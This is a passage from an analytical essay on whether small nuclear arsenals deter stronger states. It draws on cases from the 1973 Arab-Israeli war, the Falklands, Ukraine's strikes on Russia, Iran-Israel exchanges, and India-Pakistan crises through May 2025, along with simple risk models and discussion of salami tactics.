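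Coe finds the crisis histories more convincing. They suggest that Pakistan's posture made India hesitate to use serious force on Pakistani territory, and that neither India's posture nor Israel's before 1991 prevented serious attacks. India has struck Pakistan itself since the book appeared, most heavily in May 2025, so Pakistan's posture gave at best partial protection. The other postures' failures are also less surprising than they sound. India promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a state that keeps such a promise is not trying to deter a conventional attack with them. Narang's evidence therefore counts against the belief that any nuclear arsenal deters any attack, but it has little bearing on Bundy's narrower claim that the risk of losing a city deters nuclear war.

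### The costs of being believed

A state that wants others to believe it would use nuclear weapons early has to be able to do so. It may have to spread its weapons out, keep them ready and let officers fire them if contact with the leadership fails. Each step makes accidents and disobedience more likely. China accepted a weaker deterrent for decades to avoid these dangers, while Pakistan's short-range battlefield weapons increase them.

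An automatic response also removes the person who might notice a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. Under a plan like North Korea's, an officer who loses contact with the capital may have to decide within minutes whether the cause is a bomb or a broken cable.

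Specialists disagree about how prone new nuclear states are to accidents. Powell reports that Bruce Blair, Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan expected more accidents than the superpowers had, while David Karl and Jordan Seng expected fewer. Waltz saw no reason why new nuclear states should do worse than the old ones. Yet he too thought that the risk of nuclear use is what deters, so deterrence requires some risk. To the extent that a weak state depends on the chance of losing control, making its weapons safer also makes its threat less frightening.

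The stronger side may also respond by striking first. Schelling compares this to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to a state, striking first is worth 0.5, a simultaneous attack is worth 0 and being struck first is worth −0.5. Striking first is the better choice if the state thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 50 per cent. If being struck first is instead worth −2, because the state would lose most of its weapons, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A vulnerable arsenal therefore makes its owner quicker to fire, and an enemy who understands this has to worry at a lower level of tension too.

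South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for strikes on North Korean missiles if a launch appears imminent, and Kim cited it as a sign that the situation was getting worse. North Korea's law permits nuclear use if an attack on its leadership or command appears imminent. In a crisis, each side could mistake the other's precautions for signs of an imminent attack.

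## Which interests a small arsenal protects

The chance of a launch, *r*, falls as an attacker's aims shrink from overthrowing a government to taking a remote island. The attacker's gain, *G*, falls too, so a smaller risk is enough to deter the attack. Nuclear threats fail to protect minor interests because *r* usually falls faster than *G*. In the earlier invented example, *G* was 20 times smaller for an air raid than for an overthrow, but *r* was 180 times smaller.

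### The balance of stakes

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that once two states can devastate each other, having more weapons matters less than caring more about the dispute. He also thought the status quo was easier to keep than to change, according to a review of his book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* in the journal CISS Insight. People generally fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, which favours the defender.

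In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said he thinks there is an upper limit on what the United States can coerce Russia into doing, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Demands that threaten Russia's territory or its government's survival risk nuclear escalation. Similarly, a Stanton Foundation memo reports that some analysts expected a nuclear-armed Iran to have the advantage in crises with the United States because it would usually have more at stake.

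By this reasoning, a small arsenal is best at protecting the government and its core territory, and worst at protecting allies, distant possessions and prestige. Disputed land falls in between, because both sides may care deeply about it and think they are defending it.

However, nobody can observe how much a government values something, and every government has a reason to exaggerate. In September 2022 Russia announced that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, and President Vladimir Putin promised to defend them by all available means, an implied nuclear threat. Claiming the regions as Russian territory did not make the threat believable enough to stop Ukraine from recapturing the city of Kherson, the capital of one of them, six weeks later.

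### Egypt and Syria attack Israel, 1973

Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, counted sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and nineteen in which neither did. The non-nuclear side started about half of the sixteen. Nuclear weapons therefore do not deter every attack, though these totals cannot show how many they prevented. Avey argues that the weaker attackers usually took the weapons seriously and tried to limit the fighting so that a nuclear strike would do their opponent more diplomatic and military harm than good.

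Egypt is one of Avey's main cases. Its leaders knew that Israel had nuclear weapons, probably about 15 by 1973. President Anwar Sadat wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, and believed that the United States would pressure Israel only after a military shock. In 1971 he told Soviet officials that he needed to gain only "ten centimeters of land" east of the Suez Canal. On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked across the canal while Syria attacked the Golan Heights, which Israel had also occupied since 1967. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis 2012) describes how American officials had expected Israel's military superiority to deter an attack. They were right that Israel was stronger but underestimated how much Egypt wanted Sinai back.

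Sadat planned to advance six to ten miles beyond the canal and dig in. Early in the war he told the Americans that Egypt did not intend to widen the fighting, a message they could pass on to Israel. His forces later pushed further, mainly to relieve Syria, and Israel beat them back.

Egypt's restraint came at least partly from weakness. One Egyptian military official recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders", but added that Egypt lacked the capacity to cross them. Egyptian troops could not safely advance beyond the cover of their own air defences. Avey accepts that Egypt could have done little more, and argues that this weakness made the gamble reasonable. Sadat's message is better evidence of deliberate caution, though one of his advisers said it was meant to protect Egypt's cities and economy, which conventional bombing also threatened. Syria's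 restraint is just as hard to interpret. According to one account, its army halted on the second day partly to reassure Israel, but it had also failed to reach the main bridges over the Jordan.

Historians disagree about whether Israel sent a nuclear signal. On 7 October Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, suggested preparing a demonstration of the "nuclear option", and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, conclude that Israel probably made some nuclear forces more ready in the first days of the war, as a precaution rather than a signal. Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, doubts even that, because the evidence comes mainly from one American official's memory. Raz thinks the official confused the reported alert with an event around 17 October, when Israel deployed Jericho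 missiles without camouflage so that Soviet satellites would see them. By then Egypt's deeper advance had already failed, so the display cannot explain Egypt's earlier restraint.

The clearest nuclear signal of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war came from the United States, which put its nuclear forces on alert worldwide on 24 October after Soviet leaders suggested that they might intervene. According to Foreign Policy (2019), the Americans were reacting partly to a report, almost certainly false, that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt.

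Neither the Egyptian nor the Syrian army reached Israel's pre-1967 territory in the 1973 war. An American government memorandum written during the war predicted that Israel would probably use an atomic bomb rather than give up the 1967 borders. If that prediction was right, Israel's arsenal protected the country itself much better than the land it had occupied.

### Argentina seizes the Falklands, 1982

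On 2 April 1982, Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory nearly 8,000 miles from Britain that Argentina also claims. It killed no British troops in the invasion and hoped to negotiate afterwards, expecting Britain to accept the loss. It had seriously misjudged how much Britain had at stake. Britain sent a naval task force and retook the islands in June.

Argentina never threatened Britain itself and had no means to. It held back little in the fighting around the islands, where its aircraft sank several British ships. According to interviews that Avey cites, Argentine leaders considered whether Britain might use nuclear weapons if it was losing. They expected the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent it. Britain had also promised not to use nuclear weapons against states like Argentina, and MDWiki's *British nuclear weapons and the Falklands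 War* gives this promise as the reason the arsenal did not deter the invasion.

British ships carried nuclear weapons south during the Falklands War because the weapons were already on board and the navy thought that unloading them on the way would cause delay and attract attention. They were not meant as a signal. Crews moved them to the two aircraft carriers for safety, and by mid-May the carriers held 30, according to Declassified UK.

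Michael Quinlan, a British defence official, later said Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had told him she would have been willing to consider using nuclear weapons if the Falklands War had gone badly, particularly if Britain had lost a carrier. The war's official historian, Lawrence Freedman, found no record that the government considered doing so. If Quinlan's recollection is right, the stakes could have grown during the war, since losing a carrier would have mattered much more to Britain than losing the islands. An attacker may therefore judge correctly how much its opponent values a territory but misjudge how much it would value avoiding a humiliating defeat.

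### Ukraine strikes inside Russia, 2024 and 2025

Kursk is harder to explain with the balance-of-stakes argument, because nobody disputes that it is Russian. Ukrainian troops entered the region on 6 August 2024 and took more than 1,000 square kilometres, by Ukraine's count. Ukraine wanted to draw Russian troops away from its eastern front and to hold land it could trade in negotiations. It said it did not want to keep the territory, and its forces stayed hundreds of kilometres from Moscow. Russia had retaken almost all of the land by spring 2025, with help from North Korean soldiers.

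In November 2024 Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine that allows nuclear use against a conventional attack posing a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The previous version required a threat to the existence of the state. Two days after the signing, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, with no nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Western governments were then starting to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, so Putin probably meant both signals for those governments at least as much as for Ukraine.

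On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in trucks. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, while Ukraine claimed to have hit 41. Many were bombers that Russia had used to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine but that could also carry nuclear weapons. Russian doctrine lists an attack that would disrupt nuclear retaliation as a possible reason for nuclear use, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the raid did little to weaken its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Losing ten launchers could be much more alarming for a state with only 60 warheads.

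Ukraine never had the means to march on Moscow, so the limits of its attacks are weak evidence that it feared nuclear weapons. The United States could have fought Russia directly but refused to send troops, and President Joe Biden warned that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Different stakes help explain why only Ukraine fought Russia directly. Ukraine was fighting for its survival as a state, while the United States was helping a country that was not its treaty ally.

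### Iran fires missiles at Israel, since 2024

Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time in April 2024, after an Israeli air strike killed senior Iranian officers at a consular building in Damascus. It fired more than 300 drones and missiles, mostly at military targets. Iranian officials said they had warned neighbouring countries in advance, and Iran's mission to the United Nations said the matter could "be deemed concluded". In October 2024, after Israel had killed leaders of Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles with much less warning, mainly at air bases and an intelligence headquarters. Both times Iran wanted to punish Israel and discourage further attacks without starting a full-scale war.

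Iran showed less restraint after Israel attacked it in June 2025. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over twelve days, hitting residential areas and killing about 30 people. This suggests that Iran had chosen to limit its earlier attacks, but it does not show that Israel's nuclear weapons were the reason. Iran also had to fear Israel's air force and American intervention, and its supply of missiles and launchers was limited. Israel made no explicit nuclear threat in these exchanges.

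Even supporters of Israel's arsenal do not expect it to stop every missile attack. Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) calls the weapons essential for deterring nuclear threats but says only that they could "in principle" deter certain non-nuclear ones.

### What attacks by weaker states can show

None of these attackers had nuclear weapons, and most were weaker than the state they attacked, unlike a superpower putting pressure on North Korea. The cases are still informative because the threat of nuclear use should have been easier to believe. Egypt could not have retaliated against Israel with nuclear weapons, nor could Argentina against Britain. If attackers doubted that these states would use nuclear weapons over occupied land or remote islands, a superpower has even more reason to doubt that a weak state would do so over something comparable, because the weak state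 would probably be destroyed in return.

This inference is uncertain for two reasons. Britain, Israel and Russia could all respond effectively with conventional weapons, whereas a weak state might have no way to stop an attack except with nuclear weapons. Avey also argues that weak attackers can risk more because they pose little danger. A superpower's limited raid might look like the start of an invasion, so *r* could be higher for a raid by the United States than for the same raid by Argentina. The cases are therefore good evidence that nuclear weapons do not protect minor interests, but they are less useful for predicting how a cornered government would react to a large attack.

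### Taking a vital interest in small pieces

A stronger state may be able to avoid this danger by making many demands, each too small to justify nuclear use. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) analyses a version of this in which a state repeatedly changes the situation without its rival's consent, and the rival must accept each change or try to reverse it. The name comes from Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian communist leader who said he had cut off his opponents "like slices of salami".

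Suppose that a province is worth 100 units to the stronger state, that nuclear retaliation would do that state 1,000 units of damage, and that seizing the whole province at once would carry a 60 per cent chance of retaliation. The expected loss is 600 units, so the stronger state holds back. If it instead takes the province in 20 equal pieces, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of retaliation, it gains 5 units at each step for an expected loss of 2. Taking the whole province this way carries only about a 4 per cent chance of retaliation.

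This calculation assumes that the weaker state judges each loss separately. In Maass's model, a state accepts a loss if the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it could expect to save. A government that sees the pattern will count the later losses too, so *r* should rise as the losses add up. The stronger state therefore has good reason to hide the pattern, for instance by saying that its aims are limited or that a patrol crossed the border by mistake. But even a government that sees the pattern may never find a good moment to launch, because the early losses are too small to justify national suicide and by the later ones there is little left to save.

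The pieces can be concessions other than land. A stronger state might demand an end to missile tests, then inspections at one base, then the removal of launchers from a border region. Each concession could make the remaining weapons easier to find or destroy. This lowers *s* and makes the next demand safer for the stronger state, especially if it can use AI to track those weapons.

Western military aid to Ukraine followed a similar pattern, though nobody planned it as a campaign to take anything from Russia. Western governments sent rocket launchers in 2022, tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024, and later that year let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. Russia warned against these steps but did not use nuclear weapons. Its warnings still had some effect, because fear of escalation was one reason Western governments took so long over each decision.

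Gradual encroachment is difficult to deter because once the stronger state holds the new position, the weaker one has to start the next round of fighting to recover it. If both have nuclear weapons, the stronger state's arsenal makes fighting to recover it more dangerous. *Threading the Needle* describes how such an arsenal can shield small seizures. An attacker can keep the risk low by limiting the operation's area, targets, forces and length.

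In slides on the website of the research firm NSI (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman recommends tripwires, small forces that an attacker would have to fight even to make a minor advance. American troops in West Berlin served this purpose during the Cold War. Deploying tripwires can provoke the other side, and they work best when the troops belong to a powerful ally. A weak state without such an ally can post its own soldiers on the border, but their deaths would not make nuclear retaliation much more believable. The state can also lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons, as Pakistan has tried to do with short-range weapons, but it then has to convince its opponent that it would start a nuclear war over a few kilometres of ground.

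## Indian military action against Pakistan, 1999 to 2025

Pakistan built short-range nuclear weapons so that India would fear nuclear retaliation even for a shallow invasion. India, which has a much larger economy and army, has looked for ways to use force that these weapons do not deter. The two countries have had six serious crises since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Since then, India has gone from fighting only on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir to firing missiles at air bases across Pakistan, but it has not sent an army over the border.

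### The stability–instability paradox

Powell's model of limited war reproduced the stability–instability paradox, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965 and Robert Jervis later developed. If two states can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war. Each may then feel freer to start a limited fight, because it expects the other to accept a small loss rather than risk its cities.

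India and Pakistan have both acted on this logic. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, describes a recurring pattern in which Pakistan probes below the level of open war and India responds with limited military force. Most of the probes are militant attacks that Pakistan denies sponsoring.

The paradox explains India's behaviour better than Pakistan's. If everybody were sure that a limited fight would stay limited, Pakistan's warheads would not protect the militants, because India could retaliate as it liked. S. Paul Kapur, another American political scientist, argued in *Dangerous Deterrent* (2009) that Pakistan has benefited from the belief that a small war might turn nuclear. That belief makes India hesitate and leads other governments to step in to stop the fighting. Pakistan therefore gains if the nuclear balance looks a little unstable, and India has reason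 to show that it can keep a fight under control.

India's targets have moved deeper into Pakistan over the years, though not in every crisis:

| Crisis and trigger | Indian action | Pakistan's reply | Nuclear signals | Mediation and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999: Pakistani troops occupy posts in Indian-held Kashmir | Ground and air attacks on the posts, all on India's side of the line | Holds the posts, then withdraws | Veiled Pakistani threats | American pressure; Pakistan pulls out |
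| 2001–02: gunmen attack India's parliament | Mobilises over 500,000 troops but does not attack | Moves its own army to the border | Pakistani missile tests | American envoys obtain promises; India stands down with most demands unmet |
| Mumbai, 2008: gunmen kill 166 people | No military action | Air force on alert; some arrests | None in public | The United States urges restraint |
| 2016: militants kill 19 soldiers at Uri | Commando raids a few kilometres into Pakistan-held Kashmir | Denies that the raids took place | Pakistani minister mentions battlefield nuclear weapons | Little mediation; no escalation |
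| Balakot, 2019: bomber kills 40 paramilitaries at Pulwama | Air strike on one alleged militant camp in undisputed Pakistani territory | Air raid; shoots down an Indian jet and captures the pilot | Pakistan convenes its nuclear command body | American and Gulf diplomacy; Pakistan frees the pilot |
| May 2025: gunmen kill 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Four days of strikes, first on militant sites, then on air defences and air bases | Shoots down Indian aircraft; sends drones and missiles | Pakistan announces a meeting of the same body, then denies it | American mediation, which India plays down; ceasefire |

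### Kargil and the 2001–02 mobilisation

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied empty mountain posts 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held Kashmir. The posts overlooked the main road supplying Indian troops in the region. India's leaders decided to retake them without crossing the Line of Control, the ceasefire line in Kashmir. They used only infantry at first because they feared escalation. On 25 May they allowed air strikes, provided the aircraft stayed on India's side of the line.

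The first assaults failed, and India's army chief, V. P. Malik, later said that India came closest to widening the war at that point. By early July Indian troops had retaken the most important heights. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask for help, and on 4 July Pakistan announced that it would withdraw.

Pakistan's foreign secretary hinted in May 1999 that the country might use any weapon it had to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Pakistani officials deny that it made such preparations.

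India threatened Pakistan on a much larger scale after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects, close militant training camps and stop fighters crossing into Kashmir. It mobilised troops and kept them in the field for about eight months. India first planned limited thrusts into Pakistan-held Kashmir. After militants attacked an army camp in May 2002, it planned a large offensive through the Rajasthan desert.

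Neither plan was attractive. Raja Menon, a retired Indian admiral, wrote that the three services had no helicopter that could fly low over rough terrain on a dark night. India's main armoured forces were based far from the border, so Pakistan had time to man a line of bunkers, canals and minefields. India would have needed more than four to six weeks to capture even small areas. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned two militant groups and promised to curb infiltration, but did not hand over the suspects.

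*Threading the Needle* uses these two crises to test its theory of conventional coercion, which holds that a challenger needs both an operation that can succeed while staying limited and a second-strike capability strong enough that its opponent cannot credibly threaten to answer a small defeat with a nuclear weapon. The opponent can stand firm if the operation is unlikely to work, and it can escalate if the challenger's second-strike capability is weak. Only a challenger with both can force its opponent to choose between giving way and running a nuclear risk it does not want.

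On this account, India met both conditions at Kargil but had no suitable operation in 2002. The nuclear balance hardly changed between the two crises, so nuclear superiority cannot explain why India succeeded only at Kargil. The article counts thirteen demands that nuclear states backed with threats of this kind. Five succeeded, all in cases that met both conditions.

India had only about eight warheads in 1999, but the article counts them as a strong second-strike capability against Pakistan. Pakistan also had about eight, too few to destroy every airfield from which India could launch a nuclear attack, and it had no satellites to track India's mobile missiles. India's warheads would have been a weak force against the United States.

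The difference between India's two demands weakens the comparison. In 1999 India asked Pakistan to give up mountain posts that Indian soldiers were already recapturing and that Pakistan officially said its troops did not hold. In 2002 it asked Pakistan to abandon a policy its army had followed for more than a decade. Pakistan might have refused this larger demand even if India had owned better helicopters.

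### India's search for a smaller war

The slow mobilisation had given Pakistan time to prepare and the United States time to intervene. In 2004 the Indian army announced a plan, known as Cold Start, for division-sized forces that could attack within days. They would seize shallow strips of Pakistani territory to use in bargaining, and would stop before Pakistan felt its survival was at stake. The Indian government never formally adopted the plan, but Pakistan's generals took it seriously.

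Until then Pakistan had described its policy as minimum deterrence. In early 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the nuclear force, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was at stake, for example if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. India designed Cold Start to stay below these thresholds.

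Pakistan responded by lowering its nuclear threshold. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a 60-kilometre-range missile that can carry a small nuclear warhead for use against advancing troops. In 2013 it adopted the term "full spectrum deterrence" for a force with weapons of every range. Kidwai later said the policy left India "no place to hide", according to IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear posturing continues to raise serious security concerns* (2026).

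In the model's terms, Pakistan intends the Nasr to raise *r*, the chance of a nuclear launch, for a shallow invasion, because firing at tanks on Pakistani soil looks less suicidal than firing at Delhi. India tries to cancel this effect with its official doctrine, which rules out using nuclear weapons first but promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere. It is hard to be sure either government would carry out its threat. Pakistan would be risking its cities to stop a column of tanks, and India would be killing millions of people and inviting strikes on its own cities in retaliation for an attack on that column.

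The Nasr threatens troops who cross the border, but it is no use against a missile fired from Indian airspace. By making a ground attack more dangerous, Pakistan may have encouraged India to look for ways to strike from a distance.

India did not use force after ten gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, an attack it blamed on Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, first urged visible retaliation but later defended the decision to hold back. In his 2016 book *Choices*, he argued that an Indian attack would have united Pakistanis behind their army, turned the world's attention from terrorism to the danger of war, and done the militants little lasting harm. In the model, *G* was low, so the episode is weak evidence of what the warheads deterred. The crisis could also have escalated by accident. A hoax caller posing as India's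 foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on alert.

Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, has been more willing to retaliate. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri. Pakistan's defence minister said on television that his country did not keep its battlefield nuclear weapons as showpieces. Days later, Indian commandos raided militant staging posts just across the Line of Control. Pakistan said there had been only cross-border firing and no raid, a denial that spared it from having to respond.

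In February 2019 Indian jets bombed an alleged training camp near Balakot, tens of kilometres beyond the Line of Control. Satellite images suggested the bombs missed the main buildings. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shooting down an Indian jet and capturing its pilot, and Indian air defences shot down one of their own helicopters by mistake. Pakistan convened the National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and each side reportedly threatened to fire conventional missiles at the other. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that an Indian official had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for use, but nobody has confirmed this. Pakistan released the pilot within three days, which gave both governments a chance to de-escalate.

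### The four days of May 2025

*Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, is the fullest early account of the next crisis. The Stimson Center published it less than three weeks after the ceasefire. Walter Ladwig of King's College London wrote another account nine months later. Both men rely on public evidence, such as satellite images and debris, and warn that much of it is incomplete or contested.

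After the killings near Pahalgam on 22 April, India suspended its part in the Indus river-sharing treaty. On 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Seven were in or close to Pakistan-held Kashmir. The other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not attacked since the 1971 war. India avoided military targets and said so publicly.

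India probably lost aircraft because of that restraint. Air forces normally attack enemy radars and anti-aircraft missiles first, but India left them alone. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night. Clary found supporting evidence for up to four, while Ladwig puts the losses at two or more. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, later admitted that India had lost some aircraft but rejected Pakistan's figure. An Indian defence attaché attributed the losses to political limits on attacking Pakistani bases. Senior Indian commanders deny that politicians interfered, and no outsider has seen the record of the decision.

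Over the next two nights Pakistan sent hundreds of drones into India, many of them cheap decoys. India replied by attacking air-defence radars, calling this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan denied having sent any drones, so the Indian attack, which reached Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, looked unprovoked to the Pakistani public. Each government seems to have thought it was replying in proportion while the other was escalating.

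In the early hours of 10 May India struck at least eleven military sites, damaging runways and hangars at several air bases. Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time, apparently with little effect. The sequence of the strikes is unclear. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the strike on the Nur Khan air base, close to the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate", BusinessWorld reported, but some Indian reports say that India had intercepted a Pakistani missile over the town of Sirsa more than two hours before India hit Nur Khan. Clary doubts that either side could have known whose turn it was to strike.

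The fighting stopped that afternoon. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and then to India's foreign minister. Officers from the two armies agreed on the ceasefire by hotline. President Trump credited American mediation, while India says the two armies settled it between themselves. Fewer than 200 people had died, many of them under artillery fire in Kashmir. There is no evidence that either side's piloted aircraft entered the other's airspace, and neither army tried to seize and hold territory.

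Ladwig calls the Indian approach "bounded punishment", meaning several days of precise strikes that inflict military losses but stay within limits on targets and duration. He does not claim that it produces lasting deterrence.

*Threading the Needle* does not include the crisis among its cases, but its theory fits the fighting well. The strikes of 7 May were restrained, but India suffered losses in carrying them out. Those of 10 May, launched after India had weakened Pakistan's air defences, did more damage but were still limited. By then India also had far more warheads than in 1999, and it was close to being able to carry out the kind of operation the theory requires.

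The theory fits the result less well. It assumes that the weaker side suffers a defeat, such as the loss of territory, that it can reverse only by escalating. Damaged runways were not such a defeat, and Pakistan was repairing one of them the next day. Pakistan could also end the fighting without conceding anything about militants. India got a ceasefire, which was not its original aim.

### How close India came to the nuclear weapons

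Nur Khan air base is just over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary thinks that India struck so near the capital to send a political signal, and that it stayed well short of attacking nuclear facilities. He also dismisses a rumour that India hit an alleged warhead store in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. The Indian Air Force denied hitting the site, and Clary found almost no evidence that it had.

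In a later account, however, Ladwig reports that satellite images confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases, and that the Sargodha complex reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads. He found no evidence that India was aiming at the warheads. But if he is right about the entrances, India came closer to Pakistan's nuclear weapons than Indian officials have admitted, and closer than he implies when he describes the campaign as avoiding nuclear-linked sites.

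Even a conventional strike that only blocks a storage tunnel or cuts a communications link could lower *s*, and it could raise *r* if Pakistan mistook it for the start of a disarming strike.

Pakistan's public nuclear signals were milder than in many earlier crises. On the morning of 10 May its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, and about three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. The military may have aimed the announcement at Washington as much as at India.

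On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, before the heaviest strikes, he received new intelligence and telephoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Nobody has published the intelligence. Clary suggests that the Americans may have seen preparations to fire conventional missiles, or possibly a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, but there is no public evidence of such a change.

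### Official positions since the ceasefire

Modi said after the ceasefire that India had only paused its operation and would not tolerate nuclear blackmail. An Indian diplomat, Anmol Sher Bedi, repeated the point at the United Nations in October 2026 (IANS, *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'*, 2026). Bedi argued that using the fear of nuclear war to limit the consequences of terrorism makes escalation more likely. The same month, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh promised an even stronger response to the next attack from Pakistan (The New Indian Express, *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response*, 2026).

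India has not applied this policy automatically. It did not attack Pakistan after a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Not all Indian commentators think the strikes of May 2025 deterred Pakistan. *India needs a new deterrence doctrine*, a 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, said that Pakistan would "apparently" risk another such operation.

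Pakistan describes its policy as "quid pro quo plus", or answering each Indian attack at a slightly higher level. In Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), the veteran Pakistani diplomat Munir Akram says this policy persuaded India to seek a ceasefire. India says Pakistan asked for one, and Clary's timeline shows Pakistani officers repeatedly trying to reach their Indian counterparts on 10 May. Akram also says Pakistan has created a force of conventional Fatah missiles that can reach military bases anywhere in India.

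Pakistan has also reorganised its military command. A constitutional amendment created a chief of defence forces and a separate commander for strategic forces. Munir took the first post in December 2025 while remaining head of the army. General Aamer Raza became the first strategic forces commander in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Putting conventional and nuclear missiles under different commands could make India less likely to mistake one for the other, though an Indian radar operator still could not tell them apart on screen.

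### What Pakistan's bomb still prevents

In 2016 Indian commandos went a few kilometres into Pakistan-held Kashmir. In 2019 Indian jets bombed one site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 India attacked about twenty sites, including major air bases. These increasingly large attacks are the main evidence that nuclear weapons no longer protect Pakistan. Pakistan's new Fatah missile force is further evidence, because a government that trusted its nuclear weapons to prevent such attacks would have less need of conventional missiles to respond to them. IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (2026) summarises a report that calls the promise of full spectrum deterrence "both false and misleading".

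India's strikes in 2025 show that Pakistan's promise was false if it meant that full spectrum deterrence would prevent aggression of every kind. The report interprets the promise that way, and Kidwai's language encouraged that view. The strikes do not disprove the more modest claim in *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (2026), written by a Pakistani scholar in The Friday Times, that full spectrum deterrence denies India the space for a full-scale conventional war.

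History supports the modest claim that a small nuclear arsenal deters a major invasion. In 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, India invaded what was then East Pakistan, took about 90,000 prisoners and helped it become independent as Bangladesh. India has attempted nothing similar since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Even in 2025, when its missiles were getting past Pakistan's air defences, it kept its ground forces out of Pakistan and stopped after four days.

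India may have held back for reasons besides fear of nuclear war. It has little wish to govern a hostile population of about 250 million, and a long war would damage its economy. Pakistan also has a capable army. In 2002 Pakistani commanders relaxed once their troops were in position, because they believed India could not defeat them quickly. *Threading the Needle* treats this conventional strength as the main reason India's threats failed.

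India needed a quick victory partly because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. A campaign of six weeks or more would have given Pakistan's leaders many occasions to consider a nuclear strike, and given the United States time and reason to intervene. The warheads limit how long India can safely fight, and Pakistan's army makes it hard for India to win much in that time. A state with the same warheads and a much weaker army would get less protection from them.

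It is harder to say whether nuclear weapons shortened the fighting in 2025. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on the idea that a shared fear of nuclear war gives each government some confidence that the other will not force it into a humiliating defeat. American diplomats also worked harder once they became alarmed. But India had said from the first day that its aims were limited, so it might have stopped at about the same point anyway.

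Pakistan's arsenal probably still rules out an invasion meant to break up or occupy the country. It does not stop missile strikes after a terrorist attack, which is what the balance of stakes would predict.

The limit on such strikes may rise. India has promised a stronger response next time, Pakistan has promised to answer one step higher, and Akram expects the next conflict to begin at the level the last one reached. If the next crisis carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, and that chance doubled with each later crisis, the chance of at least one nuclear strike over three crises would be about 13 per cent.

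The figures are invented, but the ways a war could turn nuclear are plausible. Akram lists an accidental hit on a nuclear site, an attack on leaders or command posts, a conventional missile that the other side mistakes for a nuclear one, and an unauthorised launch. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and Pakistan did not fire back.

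## North Korea and the United States

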